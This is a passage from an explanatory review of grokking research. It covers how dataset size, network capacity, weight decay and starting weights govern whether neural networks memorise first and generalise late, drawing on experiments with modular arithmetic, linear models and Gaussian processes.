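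Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed on the reordering task, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. The limit on training time may also explain this result, which seems to contradict the prediction that the critical size is the same at every strength of weight decay. All the networks trained for only 100,000 steps. If weight decay speeds up generalising, more networks will finish in time on small datasets, even if the critical size stays the same. Most of the alternatives also had no weight decay at all, which the prediction doesn't cover.

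Ungrokking gives a quicker test because the network has already learned the rule. If it keeps the rule after long training on a small subset, that subset is large enough to sustain the rule, even if a new network would take millions of epochs to learn it. This test only works for tasks that the network can learn from more data. In Power and colleagues' experiments, the network did not generalise on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the training limit, even with 95 per cent of the table. Either the table is too small for the rule to become more efficient than memorising, or the network needed more time.

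### Larger networks and harder tasks

The minimum also depends on the size of the network. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 2,000 to 4,000 pairs from the mod 113 addition table. They varied the width, which is the number of values a network uses to represent each symbol, and trained eleven networks for each combination of width and dataset size. Networks of width 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 pairs (23 per cent of the table), while networks of width 32 needed 4,000 (31 per cent).

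Huang and colleagues conclude that larger networks have a smaller critical dataset size. However, they measured the data needed for nearly perfect accuracy and did not compare the parameter norms of the two circuits, so wider networks might simply learn the rule faster. Either way, the result is hard to explain with a theory in which the threshold depends only on what the data determine, since the table is the same at every width. Liu and colleagues allow for some difference, because real networks form fewer parallelograms than an ideal one would.

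The same experiment produced semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 pairs at every width. The accuracies are averages over eleven networks, which makes this result less convincing, since an average of 50 per cent could mean that half the networks had generalised and the rest had not. However, Huang and colleagues also show a single network of width 32 that generalised only partly with 3,000 pairs.

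They combined the critical size with a network's memorising capacity, which grows with its width, to describe four kinds of training:

- If the data exceed the network's capacity, it memorises some examples first, and then its training and test accuracy improve together. They call this progression.
- If the network can memorise all the data but has fewer examples than the critical size, it only memorises. They call this ungrokking, although the network never had the rule to lose.
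- Close to the critical size, it semi-groks.
- Above the critical size, it groks, provided it can still memorise everything.

With few enough examples, generalisation should therefore improve, then worsen, then improve again as networks get larger. The dip comes at widths where networks can memorise all the examples but still need more data to learn the rule instead. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would raise the critical size and deepen the dip. With 3,000 training pairs, the dip was indeed deeper for (a + b)² modulo 113 than for ordinary addition.

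Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how the threshold changes with the task. The experiments used a tiny language model with 11,856 weights and tasks that combine four digits, which gives 10,000 possible inputs. A run counted as a success if test accuracy reached 70 per cent. The table shows how many runs out of ten succeeded:

| Task | 2,000 examples | 3,000 examples |
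|---|---|---|
| (ab + cd) mod 8 | 10 | 10 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 8 | 10 | 10 |
| (ab + cd) mod 10 | 4 | 10 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 | 3 | 9 |

Raising the number of possible answers from eight to ten made a large difference at 2,000 examples, while changing the formula made almost none. The information needed to memorise the answers can't explain this. Storing one of ten answers takes 3.3 bits, against 3 for one of eight, which should make the critical size slightly lower modulo 10. The rule must also have taken more to store, or been harder to learn in the 1,500 epochs or fewer that the networks had. The pattern was less regular with other tasks. With 30 per cent of the inputs for (ab + c), all ten runs succeeded modulo 6 and none modulo 5.

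These are thresholds for generalising at all, not necessarily for grokking. In the runs Ootani plots in detail, for addition modulo 10, training accuracy was only slightly ahead of test accuracy.

Ootani also shows how much chance matters near a threshold. Changing the number of processor threads affects only the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results. In 49 of 300 matched pairs of runs, this alone changed whether the network generalised, though it had no detectable effect on the overall success rate. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is too small, even if the network had plenty of time to train.

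## How much data is too much

Above the critical dataset size, learning the rule is more efficient than memorising, and adding examples only increases its advantage. Comparing efficiency therefore gives a lower limit on the data for grokking but no upper one. The upper limit depends on how quickly the network can memorise the training set or learn the rule. Memorising a larger training set takes more epochs, while learning the rule does not. With enough data, the network learns the rule before it could have memorised the answers, so training and test accuracy rise together, without the delay seen in grokking.

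The network first has the circuit it learns faster, but it keeps the more efficient one. In Varma and colleagues' theory, the lower limit on data, called the critical size, is the same at any nonzero weight decay. For division modulo 113, however, Song and Ye found that doubling weight decay cut the time to learn the rule by about 30 per cent. Stronger weight decay also made memorising slow down more steeply as the data filled more of the network's capacity. It should therefore lower the upper limit on data.

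### Two ways for the delay to shrink

Kumar and colleagues trained their two-layer network on 50, 120 and 500 examples of the same quadratic function. With 50, it fitted the training set using a spurious linear pattern and did worse than random on the test set. With 120, it grokked. With 500, the linear pattern stayed weak, and the training and test losses fell together. Three sizes are too few to show where the delay disappears. These networks had no weight decay, so there is an upper limit on the amount of data at which grokking occurs even without it.

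The delay can also shrink because the network learns the rule sooner, as it did in Power and colleagues' experiments with permutations. Their datasets were close to the minimum needed to generalise. Explaining what happens with large datasets requires measuring how memorising slows down, and that slowdown depends on how much of the network's capacity the data fill.

### How much a network can store

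Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data small language models could memorise by training them on random sequences, which follow no rule. Each sequence had 64 symbols drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits they needed to encode the training data when they used a trained model's predictions. As they enlarged the dataset, this saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. These figures are lower bounds because training may miss better solutions.

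Song and Ye adapted the method to networks that give one answer per example. They add up, over all the training examples,

bits stored = log₂(V) + log₂(probability of the correct label),

where V is the number of possible labels. With 115 labels, a network that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 1/115 and stores 0 bits. One that gives the correct label a probability of one half stores 5.85 bits, and a certain one stores all 6.85. Model capacity is the largest total the network reaches on random labels at any dataset size.

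Song and Ye trained networks of six sizes on eight amounts of random data, twice each. Capacity grew almost linearly with size, at about 0.785 bits per parameter. This is less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues' figure, but the networks and training procedures were different. Song and Ye used strong weight decay and dropout, and capacity measured this way depends as much on the training procedure as on the network. Their networks had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, so they are extrapolating when they later apply the same rate to networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

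### Room to memorise is not enough

In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed that grokking occurs in networks that can store all their training data, and progression in those that cannot. Their example of progression was a network of width 8 trained on 3,000 pairs. The parameter norm typically rises during progression because the network is learning the rule to fit examples it cannot store.

Song and Ye's measurements contradict the boundary between the two. Half of the division table modulo 107 takes about 38,000 bits to memorise. A network with 137,000 parameters can store about 107,000 bits, nearly three times as many, yet at least one of its ten runs generalised with no delay. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the runs on different hardware. Many of their smaller networks also generalised at once despite having room to memorise the training set.

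A network with enough capacity to memorise its data may still take extremely long to do so. Song and Ye trained a network in two runs on 6,328 random labels, which filled 49 per cent of its estimated capacity. The runs needed 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to reach 99 per cent accuracy. In a slightly smaller network, where the labels filled 56 per cent, neither of two runs reached that accuracy within 30,000 epochs. By comparison, networks of similar size learn the rule for division modulo 113 in a few hundred epochs. Grokking therefore requires a network to overfit before it generalises, and having enough capacity to overfit does not guarantee this.

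### Timing the two processes

To test this idea, Song and Ye measured the two times separately. The memorising time, T_mem, is the number of epochs a network takes to reach 99 per cent training accuracy on as many random labels as there are in the real training set. The generalising time, T_gen, is the number of epochs it takes to reach 99 per cent test accuracy on modular division. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the table for each of the ten primes from 97 to 139. They ran each combination of prime and network size ten times and capped each run at 5,000 epochs.

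Larger networks memorised faster. When the researchers plotted memorising time against the share of capacity that the data filled,

f = dataset complexity / (0.785 × number of parameters),

the points for all the datasets fell roughly on a single curve. Doubling both the data and the network would leave f, and so the memorising time, about the same. "Too much data" therefore means too much for a network of a given size.

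The memorising time and T_gen both fell as the networks grew, but the memorising time fell more steeply. T_gen was shorter in small networks, so they showed no delay, but in larger ones the curves crossed and the network memorised first. For each prime, Song and Ye compared the size at which the curves crossed with the smallest network that showed a delay in all ten runs. The Spearman correlation between these sizes was 0.988, where 1 would mean that they rank the primes in exactly the same order. The crossing predicted the start of grokking better than the size at which capacity matches the dataset.

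The prediction was consistently too high, and grokking typically began in networks about 32 per cent smaller than the crossing indicated. The correlation also calls for caution because it rests on only ten primes and a larger prime raises both numbers, although Song and Ye did find that the crossing added information beyond the prime itself. The two numbers also share data. Song and Ye took T_gen from the same runs in which they measured the delay, using a test accuracy of 99 per cent for one and 98 per cent for the other, so only the memorising time is independent.

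Song and Ye recorded training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, but test accuracy after the epoch with dropout off. Scoring the random-label runs without dropout made memorising look two to fourteen times faster, with the largest difference in the smallest networks. That would move the crossing to smaller networks and might also reveal short delays in some of the runs they counted as having none.

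### The race for division modulo 113

Song and Ye fitted a formula to each of the two times:

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5 f),

where p is the prime and P the number of parameters. For half of the mod 113 table, the dataset complexity is about 43,300 bits. A network with 200,000 parameters has a capacity of 157,000 bits, so f is 0.276. Memorising then takes 2.94 × e^4.28, or about 212 epochs, and learning the rule takes about 124, so there should be no delay. Doubling the network to 400,000 parameters halves f to 0.138. Memorising now takes about 25 epochs and learning the rule about 57, so the network should grok.

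| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to learn the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 881 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 0.28 | 212 | 124 |
| 243,000 | 0.23 | 99 | 99 |
| 400,000 | 0.14 | 25 | 57 |

The formulas show how the order of memorising and learning the rule can reverse, but their numbers are rough. Song and Ye fitted them to values of f between 0.22 and 2.75, so the last row is an extrapolation. A second formula, which they fitted to the full range of their random-label data, gives 56 epochs for memorising in that row instead of 25, almost the same as the 57 for learning the rule.

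Real networks also showed a delay at smaller sizes than the table suggests. At three sizes between 138,000 and 155,000 parameters, all ten runs had a delay of at least two epochs, although the formulas predict that the network should learn the rule much faster than it memorises the training set. Random labels are probably harder to fit than the real answers, because a network that has partly learned the rule already gets some of its training examples right. In one run with about 554,000 parameters, the waves that the finished network used for division had begun to stand out by epoch 25. Training accuracy reached 99 per cent around epoch 55 and test accuracy around epoch 95. The network was evidently learning the rule while it fitted the training set. Song and Ye acknowledge that T_gen may include some memorising for the same reason.

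These delays are tiny compared with the delay of roughly 10,000 epochs in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition experiment. The short delays help explain when a delay first appears, but not why some are very long.

### Why memorising slows down and the rule does not

The exponential in the formula for T_mem means that each further bit of data per parameter multiplies the memorising time by the same factor. Song and Ye suggest that examples get in each other's way, since they share weights and a change that helps one can spoil another. Suppose that keeping one stored example intact cancels, on average, a share c/P of the strength of an attempted update. With n examples, the share that survives is

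(1 − c/P)^n ≈ e^(−nc/P).

If progress is proportional to the share of an update that survives, the time needed grows as e^(nc/P). For division modulo 113, Song and Ye set c to 114, one less than the number of symbols. With 6,328 examples, 2.7 per cent of an update survives in a network of 200,000 parameters and 16 per cent in one of 400,000. This choice of c gives exponents close to the fitted ones, but Song and Ye made the comparison after seeing the data. They did not measure how much the examples interfere, and they present the model as a candidate explanation.

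The rule avoids this problem because its examples do not compete for space, and an update that improves the rule on one pair tends to help with the others. In the fitted formula, the number of epochs needed to learn the rule falls by 15 per cent as the prime increases from 97 to 139. However, an epoch for the larger prime contains twice as many examples, so learning the rule takes about 75 per cent more training steps. This does not affect the race, since both times are measured in epochs. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) examines whether generalisation keeps getting faster as the training set grows beyond the size at which it first becomes possible.

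### Tables too large to grok

Using a larger network does not always bring grokking back when a table is too large to memorise quickly, because larger networks also learn the rule faster. In Song and Ye's formulas, the memorising time never falls below 2.94 epochs, while the generalising time keeps shrinking as the network grows. For large enough primes, networks of every size therefore learn the rule before they memorise the table. Setting the two formulas equal gives a critical prime of about 168, with a 95 per cent interval from 149 to 193.

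When p = 197 and half of the table is again used for training, memorising comes closest to matching the speed of learning the rule at around 2.6 million parameters. At that size, the formulas predict that memorising takes about 9 epochs and learning the rule takes between 5 and 6. Memorising is much too slow in smaller networks, and in larger ones learning the rule is faster by a wider margin.

The researchers tested this prediction on primes they had not used to fit the formulas. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. But three sizes did at 173, and one did at each of 181 and 191, all above the predicted limit of 168. So the region of consistent grokking narrows as the prime grows, but it extends past 168.

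Delay does not vanish entirely beyond that region either. At p = 197, a network with 3.3 million parameters had a delay of one or two epochs in eight of ten runs and none in the other two. This is not consistent grokking by Song and Ye's definition, though it would have been if they had stopped after the first five runs. When delays are this short, one run without a delay is enough to change the classification. The critical prime is also an extrapolation, because it depends on networks whose data fill only about 7 per cent of their capacity, well below the range used for the fit. For smaller primes, the formulas predict a second crossing in very large networks (near 5 million parameters for p = 113), beyond which grokking should disappear again. Song and Ye do not consider this crossing established.

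Raising the prime changes the task as well as the amount of data. To separate them, the researchers kept the prime at 197 and trained on smaller shares of the table. The figures below all use five runs per network size:

| Share of the table | Training examples | Smallest network with a delay in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19,306 | 3.3 million parameters |
| 40% | 15,444 | 760,000 |
| 30% | 11,583 | 210,000 |
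| 25% | 9,653 | 110,000 |

This is the most direct evidence for the upper limit on data, because the rule is the same in every row. A network with 760,000 parameters groks when trained on 40 per cent of the table, but generalises without a consistent delay when trained on 50 per cent.

The same figures show that the limit is not a fixed share of the network's capacity. At the sizes in the table, the data fill about 6 per cent of estimated capacity in the first row and 88 per cent in the last. A network with less data takes longer to learn the rule, so it can memorise the data first even if it memorises slowly. The last row is further evidence that real answers are easier to fit than random ones, since after 30,000 epochs Song and Ye's networks still could not fit random labels that filled 56 per cent of capacity.

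A fixed share of the table doesn't work as a limit either. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking on addition modulo 23 with 90 per cent of the table, which is only about 476 pairs. Their network and training method were quite different, but their result shows why a rule such as "train on less than half the table" doesn't carry over from one experiment to another.

### Other settings

Song and Ye repeated their measurements for addition and multiplication, using five primes each. The crossing again ranked the primes almost perfectly, but grokking began in networks about 60 per cent smaller than predicted, compared with 32 per cent for division. Predicting the network size at which grokking starts on a new task would therefore require first measuring the offset for that task.

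Changing the training settings gave more mixed results. When the researchers varied the training share from 30 to 70 per cent, they could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in 14 of 25 cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.982. They could do so in only 6 of 25 cases for learning rates, 5 of 15 for the size of the starting weights, and 2 of 25 for the number of layers. They call the evidence on starting weights and layers inconclusive. In nearly all the missing cases, the runs did not finish in time or the curves did not cross within the tested range, so these cases are not evidence for or against the race. The researchers also list the lack of a full theory as a limitation, since their models of training do not reproduce the fitted formula for T_gen.

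### When the data exceed capacity

Once the data exceed a network's capacity, it cannot memorise all of them however long it trains. Morris and colleagues examined this case by training models of many sizes on different amounts of ordinary text, with duplicates removed, and measuring the final loss on unseen text. Performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it, which took roughly 100,000 sequences of 64 symbols for these models. They mention one possible explanation, that a model without room to store each sequence separately has to reuse information across sequences, and what the sequences have in common also helps with new text.

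They describe this as the point where "grokking" begins, but the word usually means a delay in generalising within a single training run. They compared finished models trained on different amounts of data, and a model with more data than it can store could improve on unseen text from the start of training. Their result therefore concerns the amount of data at which generalising starts to benefit a model, and does not show whether generalisation is delayed.

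The threshold also differs. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, text had to fill the models' whole capacity before they began to generalise. Song and Ye's networks could generalise at once on modular division when the training set filled about a third of their capacity. A network can apparently learn a short exact rule that covers every example before it memorises them, even when it has ample capacity to store them all.

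Image generators provide a separate check on how fast networks generalise and memorise. Diffusion models learn to produce images by removing noise from training examples, and they can either learn what such images look like in general or reproduce particular ones. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that the time to generalise did not depend on the number of training examples, while the time before memorising began grew in proportion to it. Doubling the width of the network halved the time before memorising began. Data and network size had effects in the same direction in Song and Ye's experiments, but those effects were exponential instead of proportional.

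These models usually generalise first and memorise later, the reverse of grokking. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) notes that two groups independently found that the gap between these stages widens as the dataset grows. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) concludes that people rarely see memorising in commercial-scale training because the datasets are so large that it would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows.

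## Whether the conditions are necessary and sufficient

The three conditions are sufficient if networks grok whenever the conditions hold, and necessary if networks never grok without them. Most of the experiments so far changed the task or the amount of data. Testing sufficiency means keeping both fixed and changing only the training.

### One task, many outcomes

Pearce and colleagues trained parity networks with a range of settings and found that raising the weight decay was enough to turn permanent memorising into grokking, and grokking into immediate generalisation. They call grokking "a contingent phenomenon". In modular addition, one small network without weight decay began to generalise and then switched to memorising, while a network with other settings generalised, memorised and then generalised again. The three conditions don't account for these reversals, because they describe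 a single change from memorising to using the rule.

Even the random starting weights can determine the outcome. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer network five times on the same 1,882 pairs from the mod 97 addition table. The delay was 20,000 to 32,000 steps in three runs and 210,000 in a fourth. In the fifth, the network had not generalised after 400,000 steps.

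They then varied the weight decay of a four-layer network, with three runs at each strength:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | Memorised only |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 | 45,000 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 25,000 |
| 0.002 | 0 | Did not fit the training set |

The networks at the two ends of the table failed for different reasons. Raising weight decay tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, cut the delay to about a ninth. If that trend continued at lower values, a network with a weight decay of 0.00001 would need around two million steps. These runs stopped at 400,000, so they may have been too short. At a weight decay of 0.002, the networks could not fit even their training examples within 60,000 steps. The rule may still have required smaller weights than memorising, but training reached neither solution.

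Other settings matter too, and their effects depend on one another. One is the activation function, the fixed function each neuron applies to its input. The researchers compared GELU, which is smooth, with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In one configuration all the runs grokked, with mean delays of 45,600 steps for GELU and 196,800 for ReLU. In a narrower network with stronger weight decay and a lower learning rate, two of the five ReLU runs grokked and none of the GELU runs did.

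That failed GELU configuration is also the basis for the paper's claim that four-layer networks need extra stabilising components to grok. But four-layer networks without those components grokked in all five runs of the wider configuration, so the experiment doesn't show that depth caused the failure.

Manir and Rupa also compared a transformer with a simpler network that has no attention heads. After correcting an earlier comparison, they found that the transformer's mean delay was 1.11 times the simpler network's with standard settings for each, and 1.90 times with the best weight decay for each. They attribute the change to a poor choice of standard weight decay for the transformer. However, the transformer's mean delay over five runs was 50,800 steps with both weight decays, and the ratio rose because the simpler network's delay got shorter. The two networks also used different training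 algorithms in both comparisons, so the results can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the algorithm.

### Large starting weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced and removed the delay by changing the size of the starting weights. They trained a small network to imitate the outputs of another network of the same design, using 100 examples. When they doubled the usual starting weights, the network failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a little weight decay, and generalised sooner with more. When they halved the starting weights, it generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay, including zero.

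To explain this, they fixed the parameter norm at a series of values and minimised the training loss at each. Plotted against the norm, the training loss formed an L-shaped curve, staying close to zero above a certain norm because a network with large weights can fit the examples in many ways. The test loss formed a U-shaped curve, with its lowest values in a middle range.

A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set but generalises badly. Weight decay then has to bring the norm down. If weight decay is the only force left, the norm shrinks exponentially, and getting from a starting norm w₀ to the norm w_c at which the network generalises takes a time of

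t = ln(w₀ / w_c) / λ,

where λ is the strength of weight decay. A network that starts at twice w_c needs 0.69 units of training time if λ is 1, and 23 units if λ is 0.03. Starting at four times w_c only doubles the wait. In the imitation task, the time to reach 95 per cent test accuracy was indeed inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training set did not depend on it.

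The researchers used this idea to induce grokking in tasks where it doesn't normally appear. They trained a three-layer network with enlarged starting weights on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network fitted the images quickly and generalised much later. Another network, trained on 1,000 film reviews with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted the training set within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000 steps. With the usual starting weights, it generalised early in training. The experiment also changed the weight decay from zero to 1, so the starting weights may not explain the whole difference.

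Liu, Michaud and Tegmark almost eliminated grokking on an algorithmic task by fixing the norm at a small value. They needed a separate explanation for why such tasks grok with ordinary starting weights. For addition, a network with a poor representation of the numbers has to fit on the order of p² separate pairs, while one with a good representation has to distinguish only on the order of p sums. For p = 97, that is 9,409 pairs against about a hundred sums. A norm that suits memorising is therefore too large for the rule. This is close to the condition that the rule should be more efficient than memorising.

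It is less clear whether generalising requires one particular norm. Manir and Rupa found that the typical size of a weight at the moment of grokking was between 0.016 and 0.025 in five networks of the same width, which they interpret as a threshold. But Truong and colleagues' networks still generalised, though more slowly, when the norm was fixed above its usual level. A similar norm across runs could therefore be a result of the switch to the rule rather than a requirement for it.

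One could defend the claim that the three conditions are sufficient by arguing that training settings determine whether they hold. For example, large starting weights keep a network in the kernel regime for longer, which makes an easy task hard for that network. This defence is reasonable as long as someone measures difficulty separately. Otherwise difficulty is inferred from when the network learns the task, and the claim is true by definition. Song and Ye measured memorisation time on random labels, and Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of the two circuits, but they studied different networks and tasks. Neither experiment shows that meeting all three conditions guarantees grokking.

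### Grokking without weight decay

The condition that the rule be more efficient than memorising implicitly assumes that something in the training procedure favours efficient solutions. Weight decay does so directly, which makes it a natural candidate for a fourth condition.

Weight decay can't be a necessary condition, because networks grokked without it in Power and colleagues' division run and Kumar and colleagues' main experiments. In the *Omnigrok* experiments, a network trained on 200 examples to predict a property of molecules also generalised late without weight decay, after the researchers tripled its starting weights. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) lists further cases, including two-layer networks that Gromov (2023) trained on modular arithmetic.

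In other experiments, the delayed improvement did disappear when weight decay was removed, though rounding errors may sometimes be the cause. Xu, Vardi and Safran report that Prieto and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to grok without regularisation to these errors. Without weight decay, the logits can keep growing until the probability of the correct answer rounds to exactly 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in training, this can happen once the correct logit exceeds each of the others by about 17. The computed loss is then zero, and the network largely stops learning from that example. A network in this state may fail to generalise because of limited numerical precision rather than because it needs weight decay to favour the general rule.

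Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, even without an explicit penalty. This effect, called implicit regularisation, has some theoretical support for classification. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so without weight decay the weights keep growing. The direction of that growth matters, and Lyu and Li (2019) showed that in a broad class of networks, gradient descent gradually favours directions with a large margin for a given norm. The margin is the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the highest wrong one, so a large margin for a given norm is nearly the same thing as efficiency. On this reading, the cost condition still holds without weight decay.

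Implicit regularisation seems to have a weaker effect than weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* notes in its review of related work that without weight decay, the transition to generalisation tends to come much later and be less sharp. Kumar and colleagues explain grokking as late feature learning, which doesn't require a preference for small weights.

Another proposed condition is that training becomes unstable. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) described a "slingshot mechanism" in adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. Training alternates between stable and unstable periods, with spikes in the loss, and they linked these cycles to grokking. A spike could plausibly move a network out of a memorised solution that it would otherwise never leave.

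Instability is not necessary either. Manir and Rupa's simpler networks grokked without an adaptive optimiser. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a model that groks without slingshots, regularisation or limited numerical precision. Manir and Rupa suggest that slingshots explain why grokking delays varied about four times as much between their transformer runs as between runs of the simpler network. They did not test this, and the two sets of runs differed in architecture as well as optimiser.

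Each of these accounts involves a process that continues after the network has fitted its training set and happens to lead towards the rule. Weight decay is the best understood of these processes.

### Drifting along the fitted solutions

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir work out what a very small amount of weight decay does to training. They treat training as a continuous movement of the weights w:

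dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss. The first term moves the weights downhill on the loss, and the second pulls them towards zero.

When λ is tiny, the effect of weight decay is negligible at first. The weights follow almost the same path as they would without it and settle on a solution that fits the training set. A large network usually has a continuous surface of such solutions. The gradient of the loss is close to zero there, so the small pull from weight decay starts to matter. Any movement off the surface raises the loss, and the gradient then pushes the weights back. Movement along the surface doesn't raise the loss, so weight decay gradually moves the weights towards solutions with a smaller norm. This drift becomes noticeable after a time of order 1/λ.

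A model with two weights shows both phases. Suppose its only training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, and its weights start at (4, 0). Training first moves them straight to the nearest fitting solution, (3, −1). Weight decay then moves them along the line of fitting solutions towards (1, 1), which has the smallest norm. With λ = 0.001, the first phase takes a few units of time. The weights reach about (1.74, 0.26) at time 1,000 and about (1.01, 0.99) at time 5,000. The model fits the training example almost perfectly throughout the second phase.

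Suppose the model is then tested on an input for which it outputs w₁ alone. If the right answer is 1, the prediction is 3 just after the model fits the training example and slowly drifts to the correct value, which is delayed generalisation. If the right answer is 3, the model is correct as soon as it fits the training example, and the same drift then makes it wrong. Boursier and colleagues say that their theorem concerns optimisation and doesn't by itself imply that the test loss improves. That depends on the task, because the solution found first must generalise badly and solutions with smaller norms must generalise better. The second requirement is the cost condition again, so the theory explains how a network reaches a solution with a smaller norm but cannot show that the solution that generalises has the smaller norm.

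One experiment uses a task that meets these requirements. A model had to fill in the hidden half of a 20 × 20 table of numbers. The table had a simple structure (rank 3) that 111 numbers are enough to describe, and the model saw 200 entries. With λ = 0.001, the model fitted those entries by about time 1, but with a table far more complicated than the original. The extra components began to shrink around time 100, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the original table.

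The proof also assumes that the loss is smooth, which rules out ReLU networks, although a ReLU network in the paper's experiments behaved much the same way. It assumes that the solutions that fit the training data form a smooth surface around the point where training reaches them. Most importantly, it assumes that the weights stay bounded without weight decay. This excludes classification tasks in which a network can separate the classes perfectly, because the weights then grow without limit. Modular addition trained with cross-entropy, the standard example of grokking, is one of these tasks.

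The predicted timing can still be compared with classification experiments. In Manir and Rupa's four-layer network, the delay was nearly inversely proportional to weight decay, which fits the prediction well. Their transformer does not fit it well, since its mean delay fell from 203,000 steps to 35,000 when weight decay rose from 0.1 to 0.5, but further increases up to 5 did not steadily shorten it. Weight decay may therefore control the delay only while it is weak, after which some other part of learning the rule may be the slowest step.

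Boursier and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur without weight decay in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of choosing an answer. But Kumar and colleagues' quadratic function and the molecule experiment in *Omnigrok* both show delayed generalisation in regression without weight decay. The statement holds for a model whose training loss is exactly zero, because its weights then stop changing. In practice, researchers say a model has fitted its data once the loss is low, and the remaining loss can keep changing the weights for a long time.

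### Linear models and Gaussian processes

If the conditions are necessary, grokking shouldn't occur in a model too simple to have circuits. Miller and colleagues looked for it in linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Their model had to sort numbers x into two classes. It received x and three distracting inputs, x², x³ and sin(100x), and trained on two examples. They started the weight on x at 0.0005 and the other three at 0.9. Between epochs 20 and 1,000, accuracy was much lower on unseen numbers than on the training examples, but by about epoch 2,000 the two were similar. Without weight decay there was no such delay.

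In the linear regression example, the idea of two circuits still roughly applies, with the weight on x acting as the rule and the other weights as memory, much as in the simulation with two lookup tables. The idea of a hard problem applies less well, because the useful feature was available from the beginning and the difficulty came from starting weights chosen to hide it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that linear regression needed a very specific set-up.

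They had less trouble with Gaussian processes, which predict the answer for a new input from the training examples that resemble it. Training adjusts how resemblance is measured, including how far apart two inputs can be and still influence each other. If this distance is very short, the model can match every training example while learning almost nothing about the inputs in between. With a suitable longer distance, it can pick up a pattern. In a simple two-class task, accuracy on unseen examples rose late and stayed below 100 per cent. A similar delay appeared on a three-bit parity task with 37 irrelevant inputs.

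The researchers also fitted a Gaussian process to a sine wave from three different starting points. It grokked only when it started near solutions with low error and high complexity, from which simpler solutions were harder to reach. In the classification tasks, grokking disappeared when they removed the complexity penalty from the loss. So a model without neurons or circuits can grok, but the idea that grokking involves moving from a complicated fit to a simpler one still applies.

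That idea fails in an even simpler model. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear "student" without weight decay to reproduce the outputs of a linear "teacher" on random inputs. When there are more training examples than inputs per example, only the teacher's weights fit the training set perfectly, so there is no separate memorised solution from which the student could switch to a more efficient rule.

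The student still generalises late, because a finite sample covers some directions in the space of inputs poorly. An error in one of these directions hardly affects the training loss, so training corrects it slowly, but it counts fully in the test loss. Late in training,

test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √r)².

The test loss is about twice the training loss when r is 0.1 and 380 times as large when r is 0.9. For a very strict definition of a correct answer, the delay is approximately

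ln(1 / (1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²),

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 this gives about 40 steps for r = 0.1, 720 for r = 0.5 and 56,000 for r = 0.9. When r exceeds 1 there are too few examples to determine the teacher, and without weight decay the student never generalises perfectly. The condition on data therefore applies here almost exactly. With plentiful data there is hardly any delay, with less there is a long one, and below a critical amount the student fails. The other two conditions have almost nothing to refer to, except that some parts of the solution are slow to learn.

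Xu, Vardi and Safran studied ridge regression, which trains a linear model with weight decay, in cases where the model has more features than training examples. They proved that such a model can fit its training set early, continue to generalise badly and eventually reach an arbitrarily low test loss. Their proof applies even when the correct output is zero for every input, which is presumably the easiest rule to learn. The model starts with random weights, and training quickly corrects the part of them that affects predictions on the training examples, but only weight decay removes the rest.

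In one of their settings, with 100 examples, 1,000 features and a weight decay of 0.0001, their bounds imply that the model fits the training set by roughly step 1,500 and generalises no earlier than step 12,000. The first figure uses a standard estimate for random features. Dividing the weight decay by ten would raise the second bound to step 120,000 and leave the first unchanged.

The norm of the rule matters in this model too. The number of examples their guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of the teacher's norm, so doubling the norm multiplies that number by sixteen.

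| Linear model | Hard problem | Rule cheaper than memorising | Limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Only because of the starting weights | Yes, and the delay needs weight decay | Two examples |
| Levi and colleagues, r below 1 | No, but some directions are slow to learn | No memorised solution to compare with | Yes, the delay is longest as r approaches 1 |
| Xu, Vardi and Safran | No, the rule can be a constant zero | Yes, weight decay favours it | Yes, fewer examples than features |

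### How much of the delay comes from the accuracy threshold

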